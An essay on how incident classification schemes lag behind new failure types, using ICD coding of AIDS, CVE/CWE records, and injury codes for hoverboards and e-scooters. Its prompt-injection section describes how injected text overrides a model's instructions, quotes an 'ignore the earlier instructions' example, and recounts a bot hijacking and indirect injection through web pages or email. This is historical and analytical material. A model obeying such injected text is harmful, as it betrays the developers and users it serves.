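# The Delay Before New Kinds of Failure Get Their Own Category

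## How incidents are classified, and where the unclassified ones go

Incident classification is the sorting of reports of harm into categories so that people can count them. Governments sort deaths by cause and injuries by the product involved, security organisations sort software flaws by the mistake behind them, and a few groups have recently begun to sort failures of artificial intelligence. Regulators, insurers and research funders use these counts. Because the categories come from past experience, people recording a new kind of failure usually have no category for it. They file it under something else or leave it out, so it does not show up in the official figures. The classification lag is the time between the first occurrence of a new failure and the routine use of a category for it, and it can last for years.

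An invented example shows how a new kind of failure disappears. A regional safety office collects reports of incidents, meaning recorded events that caused harm or nearly did. It sorts them with a classification scheme, a list of categories with definitions and rules. A coder, who may be a person or a program, reads each report's narrative (the free-text account of what happened) and assigns one category. One winter, shops start selling a vest with a battery-powered heater. Some of the battery packs overheat, and the office receives six reports.

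| Narrative | Category assigned | Total last year | Total this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 61, burned on lower back by heated vest | Clothing | 31 | 30 |
| Vest left charging on sofa, sofa caught fire | House fires | 58 | 61 |
| Woman pulled off smoking jacket on stairs, fell, broke wrist | Falls | 212 | 205 |
| Driver felt sudden heat at his back, swerved, hit a post | Road vehicles | 97 | 99 |
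| Teenager blistered hand unplugging battery pack | Electrical appliances | 44 | 43 |
| Battery pack burst in coat cupboard, nobody hurt | Other | 19 | 21 |

These six incidents belong to one failure type (engineers also say "failure mode"), a group of incidents that go wrong in the same way. The coders classified each one correctly; a fall on the stairs, for example, belongs under falls. But each incident went into a different category, so no category's total changed by more than it does in an ordinary year. The grand total dropped from 461 to 459. Someone reading the annual figures would notice only that there were fewer falls.

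"Other" is the scheme's category for reports that fit nowhere else. It holds only one of the six reports, about a battery that burst in a cupboard, so an analyst who looked there for new hazards would miss the other five. The evidence against the vests is in the narratives, and even there it is patchy. For example, the account of the fall says a jacket was smoking but doesn't mention a battery.

### The main schemes and their coders

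The oldest of the big schemes is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains for diagnoses and causes of death. Its first version drew partly on the mortality tables of six European countries and left little room for tropical diseases, so countries in Africa and Southeast Asia made their own modifications. National versions are still common, and Australia, Canada and the United States each have one for hospital use. When someone dies, a doctor writes the causes on a certificate, and a coder at a statistical office, or often now a program, converts them into codes. Hospital coders work from the patient's record. In the United States, their choices also affect bills and insurance claims, which financial staff prepare using ICD codes, as *Financial stories of boring medical codes* describes.

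In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives a number to each publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of weakness behind such flaws. Writing data past the end of a memory buffer is a weakness, CWE-787. If a certain version of a browser contains that mistake and an attacker can exploit it, the browser has a vulnerability with its own CVE number. One weakness can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A CVE record is therefore roughly like an incident, although the flaw may not have harmed anyone yet, and a CWE entry is like a category. MITRE, an American non-profit corporation, maintains both lists with backing from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The organisations that issue CVE numbers, many of them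 software and hardware makers, often choose the matching CWE entry themselves.

People who classify incidents cannot always find a category that fits. In 2021 Intel disclosed a processor flaw, CVE-2021-0089, that did not closely match any existing weakness. The company borrowed the language of a generic older entry, "Observable Response Discrepancy", so the public description was vague. Scott Constable, a security researcher at Intel, concedes that such wording can leave software vendors and system administrators struggling to infer a flaw's cause or likely effects. As with the vest reports, the flaw was recorded and categorized, but in a category that obscured what was new about it.

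NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which builds on the CVE list. The database takes in new CVE records within about an hour, and analysts then add severity scores and the affected product versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Historically, they have also added CWE entries. But submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the analysts fell behind even though they completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, they have given priority to records that meet certain criteria and listed the rest as "lowest priority", with no date for processing them (NIST, 2026).

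The number of new CVEs has since grown. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gave a forecast of 96,000 for the whole of 2026 and attributed the rise to AI-assisted research. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count had already passed 100,000 by 18 November. So even a familiar kind of flaw can now stay unclassified. If the organisation that issued the CVE number didn't also supply a weakness type, the record waits for an analyst who may never reach it.

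The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tracks injuries through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). Coders read emergency department records at a sample of about 100 hospitals, give each injury a numeric code for the product involved, and write a short narrative. Statisticians then scale the sample up to national estimates. New hazards can be hard to spot in this data. A product code identifies the kind of product but not how it failed, so a ladder that collapses and a ladder someone slips from get the same code. And because each record represents many injuries elsewhere, a hazard with a few hundred victims nationwide may appear in only a handful of records.

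AI incident trackers are recent databases that collect reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. Human editors maintain the best known, the AI Incident Database, and accept near misses such as Incident 8, which concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents, compiled from over 3,000 published reports, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The database has two separate classification schemes, one for the kind of harm and one for the technical cause. Researchers had applied the harm scheme to 214 incidents and the cause scheme to 188, each less than a third of the total. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the independent AIAAIC repository gather similar public reports by other methods.

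### Why every scheme has an "other"

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, two scholars of information systems, made residual categories a subject of study in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which uses the ICD as one of its main cases. They describe an ideal scheme as one that sorts everything by one consistent principle, has no overlapping categories, and has a place for every item in its domain. They found no working scheme that met these requirements and doubted that any could. Coders still have to enter something for every case, so schemes have residual categories for what *Enacting silence* (Star and Bowker, 2007) says "cannot be formally represented within a given classification system".

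Cases go unclassified for different reasons. The international commission that revised the list of causes of death in the early twentieth century named several: the certificate held too little information, medicine had not yet characterised the disease well, or the doctor had not finished the diagnosis. A poorly characterised disease may be a new one, the kind an analyst would most like to find. But once coded, such a case looks the same as one where a tired doctor took a shortcut. Shortcuts can be very common. A Berlin table from around that time lists 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis, and 12,844 (88% of the total) of bronchitis with no further detail.

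The managers of the International Classification of Diseases spread the cases that fit no specific category across the whole scheme. "Not elsewhere classified" appears throughout, but never as a top-level heading. This makes sense because collecting the uncertain cases in one place would make the figures for that part of the list useless. But spreading them out also makes it hard to see how much the scheme fails to capture. Jacques Bertillon, the French statistician behind the first international list, estimated that "other" would account for over half the causes of death in Paris in 1900 if all the residual categories were combined.

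Some unclassified cases are recorded under a vague category with a respectable medical name rather than under "other". At the list's first revision, the American delegates proposed dropping "children's convulsions" and one form of eclampsia as ill-defined. The committee refused because the deaths would have moved to "unknown causes" and discredited the statistics. Readers of the tables therefore could not tell that these deaths were effectively unclassified.

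A classification scheme can also put things in a residual category on purpose. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, quotes the standard classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which reserved codes ending in 99 for jobs "not elsewhere classified" and had 77 such categories at the time. An occupation went into one of them if too few people held it. Star points out that this rule puts "Prime Minister" in a residual category, and that a health scheme with the same rule would put a rare case of bubonic plague in one too. Nearly every type of failure is rare at first, so a threshold based on numbers hides new types when a warning would be most useful.

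Such rules can be defended because a category with three cases a year yields no usable statistics, and a very long list slows coders down and makes them more likely to fall back on a few favourite codes. Recording a case as "other" is also better than guessing a precise code. Star sees a conflict between two legitimate purposes, measuring what is common and catching the single event that matters, and offers no simple fix. The Paris and Berlin figures are more than a century old, and diagnosis has improved a great deal since, but coders still face the same pressure wherever a form requires an entry and they have nothing suitable to put in it.

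### Comparing years and keeping up

The people who run a scheme hesitate to add a category each time something new appears, because every change to the list makes years harder to compare. If the safety office adds "heated clothing" next January, the count in that category will jump from zero and the counts in several older ones will dip slightly, even if heated vests are no more dangerous than before. Leaving the list unchanged avoids this problem, but the categories then describe current incidents less and less well.

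The managers of the ICD have at times strongly favoured stability. The 1938 conference on the fifth revision gave up many possible improvements to try to keep the contents, number and even numbering of the items unchanged, so that successive lists would stay comparable and clerks would not have to change their habits. The US approach to later revisions accepts more disruption. *Comparability of Cause-of-death Between ICD Revisions*, a page from the US health statistics office, states that revisions bring in new medical knowledge and sometimes break the comparison between two years. The office therefore studies the size of the break when it introduces a new revision.

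A recent case from cybersecurity shows how large the effect can be. Each year MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, partly by how many CVE records map to each. CWE-269, which covers improper management of user privileges, had 219 records in 2025. Other records about privileges had gone to more specific entries beneath it, including 88 to a single entry. If MITRE had counted all the specific entries under CWE-269, the total would have been 633, and MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025) says this would probably have kept CWE-269 in the top 25. Its absence from the ranking is thus poor evidence that programmers have become more careful with privileges. The finer categories make it easier for developers to see what to fix, but they also mean that the trend line has to be rebuilt.

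Changing a scheme also creates work for its users. On 28 October 2026 MITRE released CWE 5.0, which lists 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new, in a redesigned data format that would break some of the software that reads the list. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it therefore published a parallel edition, 4.21, in the old format. Users who stay with the old format avoid the disruption for now, but they get some of the new concepts only in reduced form or as notes.

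Leaving a classification unchanged can also do harm, and the best-known example is the early years of AIDS in the United States. American doctors reported the first cases in 1981, but the ninth revision of the ICD, then in use, had no entry for the disease. *Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Mortality*, a set of notes on the US data, records that the national hospital survey for 1984 and 1985 counted AIDS under code 279.19, a residual category for "other" deficiencies of cell-mediated immunity. Deaths were recorded under whatever cause the certificate named, which might be pneumonia, a skin cancer or an immune disorder. Star recounts that people who did not fit the early picture of a gay men's disease, such as recipients of blood transfusions, remained "not elsewhere categorized" for several years. In the same decade, activists picketed and staged sit-ins over the federal government's failure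 to pay for research.

The lack of a code was hardly the main reason for the funding shortage. Star's account gives far more weight to stigma, and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) counted AIDS cases separately from early on, so the epidemic was never wholly invisible. But the people who pay for care rely on routine records. The CDC's *Revision of HIV Classification Codes*, which announced revised HIV codes from 1 January 1988, listed "agencies that finance medical care" among those who would now be able to monitor HIV diagnoses accurately. US death statistics have a category for HIV only from the 1987 data onward, six years after the first reports.

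## Measuring the delay: which dates to record

One measure of the delay is the six years between the first AIDS reports and the first US death figures for HIV. The delay would be longer if measured from the first infection, or to the point when coders routinely used the new category. A measured delay therefore means little without its start and end dates. Seven dates are worth recording for each failure type.

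| Date | What fixes it | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | Earliest narrative or other record that shows the same mechanism | Whether the early case is really the same failure type |
| First public report | A dated publication | Whether earlier private reports count |
| Naming | First dated text that uses the name in its present sense | Little, unless there were rival names |
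| Formal proposal | The scheme's log of submissions | Whether a partial or informal suggestion counts |
| Issue of the category | The scheme's release notes | Very little |
| Routine use | The share of new cases that coders put in the category | How high the share must be |
| Recoding of old cases | Change logs of the old records | How many records must change |

The dates between a failure type's first occurrence and the routine use of its category help to locate the delay. If the type has had a name for two years but nobody has proposed a category for it, the scheme's managers need to make proposals easier or have their own staff look for new types. If a proposal has been in the queue for two years, the problem is in their review process.

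The middle dates usually come from dated documents, but the first and sixth depend on someone reading narratives. For the heated vests, nobody could date the first burn without rereading reports filed under clothing, falls and road vehicles. Routine use also needs a rule, such as the first quarter in which coders assign the category to 80% of the new incidents that belong in it. An analyst can check that only by recoding a sample of narratives. The first use is much easier to date, but a category used only once produces no usable count.

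### Prompt injection, date by date

Prompt injection is a convenient case because most of the steps left dated records. Many programs built on a language model combine the developer's instructions with text from a user or a web page and send both to the model in a single input. The model has no reliable way to tell the two apart, so the user or web text can override the developer's instructions. In a well-known early demonstration, the data scientist Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the earlier ones and reply "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so.

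In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) reproduced Goodside's examples on 12 September 2022 and proposed the name "prompt injection". He took it from SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database runs a user's input as a command. The date of the name is about as firm as such dates get, though the sources differ by a day on Goodside's tweet. Willison says it was posted "yesterday", but the copy in the AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) is dated 12 September. Time zones may explain the difference.

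Prompt injection was reported before it was named. According to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI safety startup Preamble emailed OpenAI about the flaw on 3 May 2022 and received an acknowledgement within 30 minutes. Preamble kept this private until 22 September, ten days after Willison's post. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also credits Preamble's Jon Cefalu with a report to OpenAI in May. The date is probably right, but the detailed evidence is Preamble's own account, published after the flaw had become famous.

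*Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) is a better source for the first public report. This preprint of 5 September 2022 described a major security vulnerability in GPT-3 a week before prompt injection got its name. Its abstract does not contain the words "prompt injection", so anyone who searched abstracts for that term would miss it.

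The date of first occurrence is harder to settle. Preamble's tests in May were demonstrations. If an occurrence has to involve a product in public use, the earliest candidate here came three days after the name. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot belonging to the jobs site Remoteli.io on 15 September 2022 and made it repeat phrases of their choosing. The database attaches four reports to this incident, and two of them, the preprint and Willison's post, are dated before it happened. Willison added the bot to his post later, which shows that the date on a web page is good evidence only for the text that was there on that day.

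In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a second version of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that someone else's model later retrieves. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems, and called it indirect prompt injection. If it is a failure type of its own, it needs its own seven dates, which begin about five months after those for the first version.

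The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security problems, listed prompt injection sooner than MITRE did. Steve Wilson, a software executive, wrote the first draft of a list specific to language models over a weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Version 1.0, dated 1 August (OWASP, 2023), put prompt injection at the top of the list 323 days after it was named. However, the list is a checklist for developers, and CVE records use CWE numbers, so it did not affect the counts of recorded flaws.

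CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", is the entry that could change those counts. In January 2026, the history in MITRE's *CWE-1427* listed one submission, from Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian, on 21 June 2024. A working group on AI commented on 13 September, and MITRE released the entry on 19 November 2024. The period from naming to release was 799 days. On this record, 648 of those days passed before the first submission and 151 after it. This suggests that MITRE moved fairly fast and that security researchers were slow to submit a proposal.

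In a newer version of the history, most of the delay instead comes after the first proposal. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a copy that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre keeps and that includes changes up to October 2026, credits two more people with submissions on prompt injection, dated 27 March 2023 and 22 August 2023. MITRE used portions of both in the final entry. Counting from the earlier submission, the wait before a proposal shrinks to 196 days and the wait after it grows to 603, which is three quarters of the unchanged total.

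The history does not include what the two submissions contained, so it is unclear how much weight this deserves. If they were rough notes, June 2024 may still be the fairer date for a formal proposal. It makes sense to record both dates and state which one an interval uses.

| Event | Date | Days from naming |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to OpenAI, by Preamble's account | 3 May 2022 | −132 |
| First public report | 5 September 2022 | −7 |
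| Naming | 12 September 2022 | 0 |
| Hijacking of the Remoteli.io bot | 15 September 2022 | 3 |
| Earliest submission to CWE | 27 March 2023 | 196 |
| OWASP list, version 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | 323 |
| Rattray's submission to CWE | 21 June 2024 | 648 |
| Working-group comments | 13 September 2024 | 732 |
| Release of CWE-1427 | 19 November 2024 | 799 |
| Routine use | Not established | – |

It is also unclear how much of prompt injection the November 2024 release covered. OWASP (2023) includes both direct and indirect prompt injection, and treats "jailbreaking", in which users talk a model out of its restrictions, as the direct kind. MITRE warns coders that jailbreaking and indirect injection may have a different root cause and so may need a different CWE entry. Read strictly, that warning means indirect injection still had no entry of its own after the release. Some coders read it loosely.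 A June 2026 record for the programming tool Eclipse Theia, in CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, describes an indirect injection and carries CWE-1427 together with an older code.

### What the early cases were filed under

Two flaws in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building programs on language models, show how databases classified prompt injection in the meantime. The first, CVE-2023-29374, dates from 5 April 2023. An arithmetic component passed the model's output to Python to run, so an attacker who could steer the model could run any code. In MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the weakness type field originally held only "n/a". CISA filled it with CWE-74, a broad entry for injection of all kinds, on 12 February 2025, when CWE-1427 had been available for 85 days. GitHub's advisory for the same flaw, in CIRCL's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), lists both CWE-74 and CWE-94, code injection.

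The second flaw, CVE-2023-32786, let an attacker use prompt injection to make a LangChain service fetch data from any web address. Its change history, in *CVE-2023-32786* (2023), shows that NIST assigned CWE-74 on 27 October 2023, a week after publication. No better category existed then. GitHub's version, in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-32786* (2023), adds CWE-918, which covers tricking a server into making requests. Both codes are defensible. CWE-918 describes what the attacker gains, and CWE-74 is a broader category that includes prompt injection.

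Nobody can count prompt injection flaws using either code, and recoding has not fixed this. NIST last modified the second record on 17 June 2026, nineteen months after the new category, CWE-1427, came out, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) still lists only CWE-74. A search for records under CWE-1427 would therefore miss this flaw, even though CVE Find's *CWE-1427* (2024) shows that MITRE uses it as an example of that category.

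Larger samples suggest that much of this material still falls under the older categories. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* examined flaws in which a language model is one step in the attack.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) counted 99 different CWE numbers in GitHub advisories for language-model packages and found no weakness specific to language models. It put 65.9% of the advisories under four older entries for injection and code execution, including CWE-74. Part of the reason is that many flaws in such packages are ordinary programming mistakes, such as loading untrusted files, and an old code is the right one for them.

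The earliest CVE record that CIRCL lists under CWE-1427 is a GitLab flaw from 13 February 2025, and by mid-November 2026 it listed 29. Whether or not that amounts to routine use, the full classification lag is longer than the 799 days from name to category.

### How many incidents a delay hides

The cost of a lag depends on how fast the new failure spreads. Suppose that incidents arrive at a rate of r₀ a month at the start and grow exponentially at a rate g, so that after t months they arrive at r₀e^(gt) a month. Adding up all the incidents from the start to the end of a lag of T months gives the number that nobody counted under their own category:

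U = r₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g

If the rate doubles every six months, g is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 6, or about 0.116 a month. Starting from 10 incidents a month, about 1,660 incidents are missed during a lag of 26 months, which is roughly the 799 days of prompt injection. With a lag of 20 months, about 790 are missed. Cutting the delay by less than a quarter removes more than half of the missed incidents because more incidents occur in the later months. Without growth, only 260 would be missed in the same 26 months.

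The starting rate and doubling time here are illustrations, not estimates for prompt injection. The formula assumes that growth stays exponential and that coders miss every case before the category is introduced and none afterwards. If adoption is slow, T has to extend until the category is in routine use, and the result is less precise.

The formula also helps rank the disputes over dates by importance. If the same growth curve extended back forever, the incidents before the start would total r₀/g, or about 87 in this example. Moving the start from Willison's post to Preamble's email would add about 34, while an extra month at the end of the lag would add more than 200. So for estimating how much the official figures missed, the date of routine use matters far more than who saw the problem first.

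### Start dates chosen in hindsight

The start date matters much more for judging how slow a scheme is, and it tends to shift. Once a failure type has a name, people look for earlier examples, and the harder they look, the earlier the start date becomes. People search hardest for early examples of famous failures, so those failures have the longest measured delays, even if their categories were added no later than others.

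The reader comments under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) give possible start dates more than fifty years apart. Cefalu wrote that he had discovered the issue on 3 May 2022. Another reader, Clive Robinson, traced it to the late 1960s, arguing that computers have never had a reliable way to separate instructions from data. A third asked whether it was just an AI version of a Microsoft Word macro.

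Robinson has a point, but he is describing a much wider type of failure than CWE-1427, which covers only language models. The start date should fit the category that ends the interval, so the delay for CWE-1427 cannot be measured from the 1960s. It helps to write down the rule for choosing a start date before searching, for example "the first dated report that shows the mechanism in a system people can use", and to apply it to every type in the sample. If two dates fit the rule, the delay is a range.

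A lag measured in hindsight can also look too short. An early case with a vague narrative may be impossible to recognise later, and a company may never publish a private report. If Preamble had not published its emails, the record would begin in September 2022.

### Types that are still waiting

Measuring lags only for failure types that already have a category makes the average too short, because it leaves out those still waiting, including the worst delays. This is the easiest way to collect lags, by going down a list of categories and looking up when each problem first appeared. A researcher who did this with the CWE would include prompt injection and the Spectre family of processor flaws, which both have entries, but would miss failure types that have waited ten years without one.

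The same error can create a false impression of progress. Among failure types that first appeared in the past two years, every one that already has a category got it within two years, and the slower ones don't have a category yet. The average lag, plotted by year of first appearance, will therefore fall towards the present even if nothing has improved.

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, handles this by keeping the unfinished cases. If a failure type has gone 30 months without a category, the analyst knows that its lag is longer than 30 months. Statisticians call such a case censored. The usual technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, goes through the waiting times in order. Each time a type gets its category, the analyst calculates the fraction of types still under observation at that age that remained without one.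 The analyst then multiplies these fractions together.

In an invented example of eight failure types, four got their own category after 8, 14, 20 and 26 months, and the other four still have none after 10, 24, 30 and 40 months.

| Months waited | Types under observation | Types that got a category | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| 14 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 58% |
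| 26 | 3 | 1 | 39% |

At 14 months, only six types remain under observation, because one already has its category and another is just ten months old. The share of types still without a category drops below half at 26 months, which is the estimated median lag. Counting only the four types that already have a category, the median is 17 months.

Eight cases are far too few for a firm estimate. The method also assumes that types still waiting for a category are as likely to get one as others of the same age, which is wrong if the managers have already turned some of them down. Some types will never get a category because the failure dies out or a broader entry absorbs it. The analyst should record those as a separate outcome, since treating them as still waiting would imply that they will eventually get one.

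The method also needs a list of the failure types still waiting for a category, with their start dates. A classification scheme cannot supply this list, so the analyst has to build it from the incident reports.

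## Finding a new type among the reports

An analyst who wants that list needs ways to spot failure types that no category describes. People who handle individual cases notice some of these types when a case seems odd. Others are found only when someone counts the accumulated records, searches their text or runs a program that groups similar reports. Each of these methods misses some types.

### A person who notices

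Sandy Ford, a drug technician at the CDC, saw signs of AIDS before anyone had published a report on it. From January 1979 she handled requests for medicines that American doctors could not get elsewhere. One was pentamidine, which the CDC imported for rare cases of African sleeping sickness. Doctors also used it against *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, then found mainly in children with immune deficiencies and adults on drugs that suppress the immune system.

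According to *In Memoriam*, Schultz and Bloch's (2016) obituary of Ford, requests for pentamidine rose in early 1981, and the new patients were adult men. A New York doctor asked for a second course because the first had failed, which was unprecedented. Two weeks later, another New York doctor told Ford about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi sarcoma, a rare cancer. She reported the cluster to her supervisor.

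The first published report followed on 5 June 1981, but it came from doctors in Los Angeles. It described five young men with the pneumonia at three hospitals between October 1980 and May 1981. *AIDS* (2011), a CDC history, credits the report's speed to Michael Gottlieb and his Los Angeles colleagues, who worked closely with a CDC officer. The first peer-reviewed article took another four months. Ford and the Los Angeles doctors seem to have noticed the same disease separately. It is harder to say how much her warning sped up the federal response, since the obituary is a tribute by retired CDC staff.

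Ford's position helped her notice the pattern. The CDC supplied pentamidine itself because no approved version was on sale and demand was low, as it explained in a 1984 notice. Cases that would have looked like isolated oddities to individual hospitals therefore all reached Ford, who normally received few requests and kept careful records. She also heard details that cause-of-death codes don't include, such as that a patient had not responded to the first course.

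Few new failures pass through a single point where someone can notice them. If every pharmacy had stocked pentamidine, nobody at the CDC would have seen orders rise. An office also can't measure how well its staff spot unusual cases, because nobody records the ones they miss. If it replaces an experienced clerk with an order form, it won't know which cases it now overlooks.

### Watching the residual category

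A more systematic approach is to count the reports in "other" every month and investigate when the number jumps. If reports arrive independently and average n a month, the count typically varies by about √n through chance alone, so an analyst might investigate only when it exceeds n + 3√n. With an average of 20 reports, that takes 14 extra reports. With an average of 2,000, it takes about 135. The larger the "other" category, the more cases of a new failure it can contain before the count prompts an investigation.

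Only some of the residual codes in NEISS, the product injury system, suit this method. The *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023), a history of every code the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has used, lists code 9999 as covering products with a "code to be assigned" since 1993. This code is close to ideal, because coders should use it only when they recognise a consumer product and find no code for it. A less suitable code is "toys, not elsewhere classified", which replaced 30 separate toy codes in 1983 and lasted until 2010, so a new toy hazard would have had to stand out among reports on all the toys those codes had covered.

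Some codes combine reports of unlisted types with reports that don't name a type. In 2003 the CPSC merged "other ladders", used when the coder knew the kind of ladder and it wasn't on the list, with "ladders, not specified", used when the record didn't name the kind. If the number of reports under the merged code grows, the cause could be a new design of ladder or hurried note-taking, and the count alone can't distinguish them.

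Even a well-designed residual category misses a new type when its reports seem to fit an old code, as most of the heated-vest reports did. Hoverboards and electric scooters are a real example.

### Searching the narratives

NEISS coders take about 30 seconds to review an emergency department record and another two minutes to code it if it qualifies, according to CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Follow-up Activities for Product-Related Injuries*. In 2023, half of the records arrived within 7 days of treatment and 90% within 52 days. Slow reporting therefore doesn't explain why a new product goes uncounted for years.

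The small sample is a bigger limitation. Only 77 of the planned 100 hospitals were taking part at the start of 2025. In 2017, the national estimate of 22,900 hoverboard injuries came from 683 records, or about 34 injuries per record.

Hoverboards, which riders steer by leaning, went on sale in 2015. By then, NEISS code 5042 had covered powered scooters and skateboards for 17 years. It had worked well when powered scooters first became popular, and CPSC staff used it to find a year's worth of cases and follow them up. Hoverboards fitted the code's title well enough, as did the electric scooters that rental companies began placing in major cities in late 2017. *Estimated Incidence of Electric Scooter Injuries in the US* (Farley, Aizpuru and colleagues, 2020) dates the start of the electric scooter boom to that time.

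| Product | Earlier code | Later code | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoverboards | 5042, powered scooters and skateboards | 5025, hoverboards and powered skateboards | January 2020 |
| Electric scooters | 5042, powered scooters and skateboards | 5022, powered scooters | January 2020 |
| Scooters of unstated kind | 5042, or 1329 for unpowered scooters | 5024, unspecified scooters | January 2020 |
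| Electric bicycles | 3215, mopeds and power-assisted cycles | 5045, electric bicycles | 2024 |

Hoverboards thus went more than four years without a code that named them. The code they eventually got also covers powered skateboards and, since 2022, powered unicycles. For electric scooters, the gap was a little over two years from the start of the rental boom, although some people would say they had a category all along. Tark (2026), in *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns*, describes another problem with the old codes. Many emergency records listed only "scooter", so coders had to choose between powered and unpowered without knowing which was right. The 2020 revision added an "unspecified" code for such cases.

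#### What the searches recovered

Tark, an analyst at the CPSC, later used the narratives to separate the products, searching the 2017 to 2019 records under code 5042 for phrases such as "electric scooter" and "dockless scooter", brand names and variant spellings. The results, scaled up to national estimates of emergency visits, are below.

| Year | Electric scooters | Hoverboards | Both together |
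|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10,600 | 22,900 | 33,500 |
| 2018 | 20,300 | 26,400 | 46,700 |
| 2019 | 39,100 | 22,200 | 61,300 |

Electric scooters and hoverboards together caused 83% more injuries in 2019 than in 2017. Scooters accounted for all of the increase. Their injuries nearly quadrupled, while hoverboard injuries were slightly lower in 2019 than in 2017. Someone who saw only the combined number might have aimed a safety campaign at the wrong product. The scooter estimates are rough, and the standard error for 2019 is about a third of the estimate, but the number of scooter records in the sample also quadrupled, from 185 to 761.

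Doctors were searching for these injuries in their own hospitals well before the codes changed. For *Injuries Associated with Hoverboard Use*, Weingart, Glueckert and colleagues (2017) searched the records of ten emergency departments in Virginia for the word "hoverboard" and found 83 patients between Christmas Eve 2015 and the end of June 2016. Their search period began four years before NEISS had a hoverboard code.

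That search was easy because the product had a distinctive name. Scooters are harder to search for. For *Injuries Associated With Standing Electric Scooter Use*, researchers at two Los Angeles emergency departments searched doctors' notes for "scooter" and the rental brands "bird" and "lime". Because those words have other meanings, two of the researchers then checked the records by hand.

*Utilization of Automated Keyword Search to Identify E-Scooter Injuries* describes a program that took just over nine hours to search 186,987 charts from a hospital system serving the Washington, DC area for the string "scoot". It found 890 charts, and manual review confirmed 235 of them, or 26.4%, as electric scooter injuries. The other 655 were false alarms. They were only 0.35% of the charts without a confirmed scooter injury, but nearly three quarters of the hits, because true cases were so rare. Reading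 890 charts is still far less work than reading 187,000.

Search terms and product codes also determine what the analyst is counting. *Risk of hospital admission related to scooter trauma injuries* reports 1,191 electric scooter cases in NEISS from 2013 to 2018. Hospitals admitted 49 patients under 20, and 23 of them were between five and nine years old. That suggests the count included children's motorised toys as well as the scooters that adults rent, so it would be a poor measure of the rental boom.

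#### What the searches missed

A keyword search finds only what somebody wrote down. To check for missing cases, CPSC staff contacted people injured in 2024 and asked what they had been riding. Of 31 completed follow-ups on "unspecified" scooters, 16 involved electric ones. The follow-ups also confirmed 88 injuries involving electric bicycles. Coders had put 53 of these under the code for ordinary bicycles, even though a code for electric ones was available by then.

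These percentages are uncertain because most people didn't respond. Staff selected 2,010 bicycle cases and completed 435 follow-ups. Better search terms would probably not have helped much with the 53, because if the hospital record had mentioned an electric motor, the coder would have had a reason to use the new code.

Keyword search also depends on someone thinking of the word, so it is better at measuring a new type than at discovering it. The CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* page suggests searching narratives for things that have no code, such as people injured while eating on a bicycle. Analysts can check a danger they already suspect this way, but they will not search for hoverboards if they have never heard of them.

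#### NEISS in 2026

In April 2025 NEISS lost the All Injury Program, under which the CDC had paid since 2000 for data on injuries that did not involve a consumer product. A source quoted by Carrier Management (2025) expected data collection to fall by 20 to 65 percent. The loss could make new hazards harder to find, because coordinators had been recording injuries whether or not they recognised a product behind them. Now, if a coordinator doesn't connect an injury with a product, there may be no record to search later.

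The CPSC is also replacing the coordinators. In July 2026 it announced NEISS-R, a redesigned system that uses electronic health records and should be fully in effect by the start of 2027. CPSC (2026) says the old system covered roughly 70 hospitals and left out 14 states, and the new one will detect rare and fast-growing hazards far sooner. A contractor, Konza Health, will automatically extract data on all emergency patients at a target of 100 hospitals in 50 states, according to Burr & Forman's *CPSC's NEISS Overhaul*.

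More records would help with rare hazards, but the agency has published few details, and the benefit depends largely on whether the extracted data includes the doctors' free text. If it does, analysts will have more to search than a coordinator's summary. If the data is mainly diagnosis codes, they will learn that a patient broke a wrist but not what the patient fell from.

### Comparing proportions

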